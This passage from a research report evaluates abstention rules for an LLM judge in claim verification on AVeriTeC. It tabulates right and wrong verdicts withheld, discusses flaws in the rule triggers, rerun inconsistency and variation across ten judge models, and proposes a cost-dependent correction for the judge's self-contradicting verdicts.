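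| Rule | Right verdicts withheld | Wrong verdicts withheld | Pays when $c$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one passage must clearly agree with the verdict | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| For reported statements, the passages must establish who said what and when | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| The judge must report a conflict if, and only if, passages disagree | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| All rules | 10 | 14 | 0.7 |

The rules look worse when judged by accuracy, the measure Pavlíček and colleagues used. On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims, accuracy fell from 71% to 65%. Replacing a wrong verdict with an abstention doesn't raise accuracy if the claim could have been settled, so they class nine of the 14 wrong verdicts the rules withheld as neutral. An operator who would rather abstain than be wrong would count those nine as benefits.

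The rule about reported statements is still hard to defend in its present form. It is triggered by a list of verbs, so the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" triggered a review even though "states" is a noun here. The trigger needs repair, but an operator who saw only the final verdicts might have replaced the judge instead. The judge's own 15 abstentions need a different remedy, such as specifying which inferences it may make. For example, when a film was described as science fiction, the judge did not count that as refuting the claim that it was a horror film.

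These counts are small, and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system. The judge was also inconsistent. When rerun on identical input for all 293 claims, it changed its verdict on 20.

The effect of the rules also depends on which model acts as the judge. When ten models judged the same passages under slightly different rules, the net change ranged from four correct verdicts gained to 15 lost. The model that lost 15 did so mostly because it often rated the evidence as covering too little of the claim, even when its verdict was right. An operator who changes the judge should measure the effect of the rules again.

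Some refusals can be corrected without another model call. In 27 cases across the ten models, the verdict contradicted every passage assessment the judge had made with confidence. Taking the verdict from those assessments would have given the reference verdict in 19 cases and turned an abstention into a wrong answer in the other eight, so the correction is worth making only if $c$ is below about 2.4.
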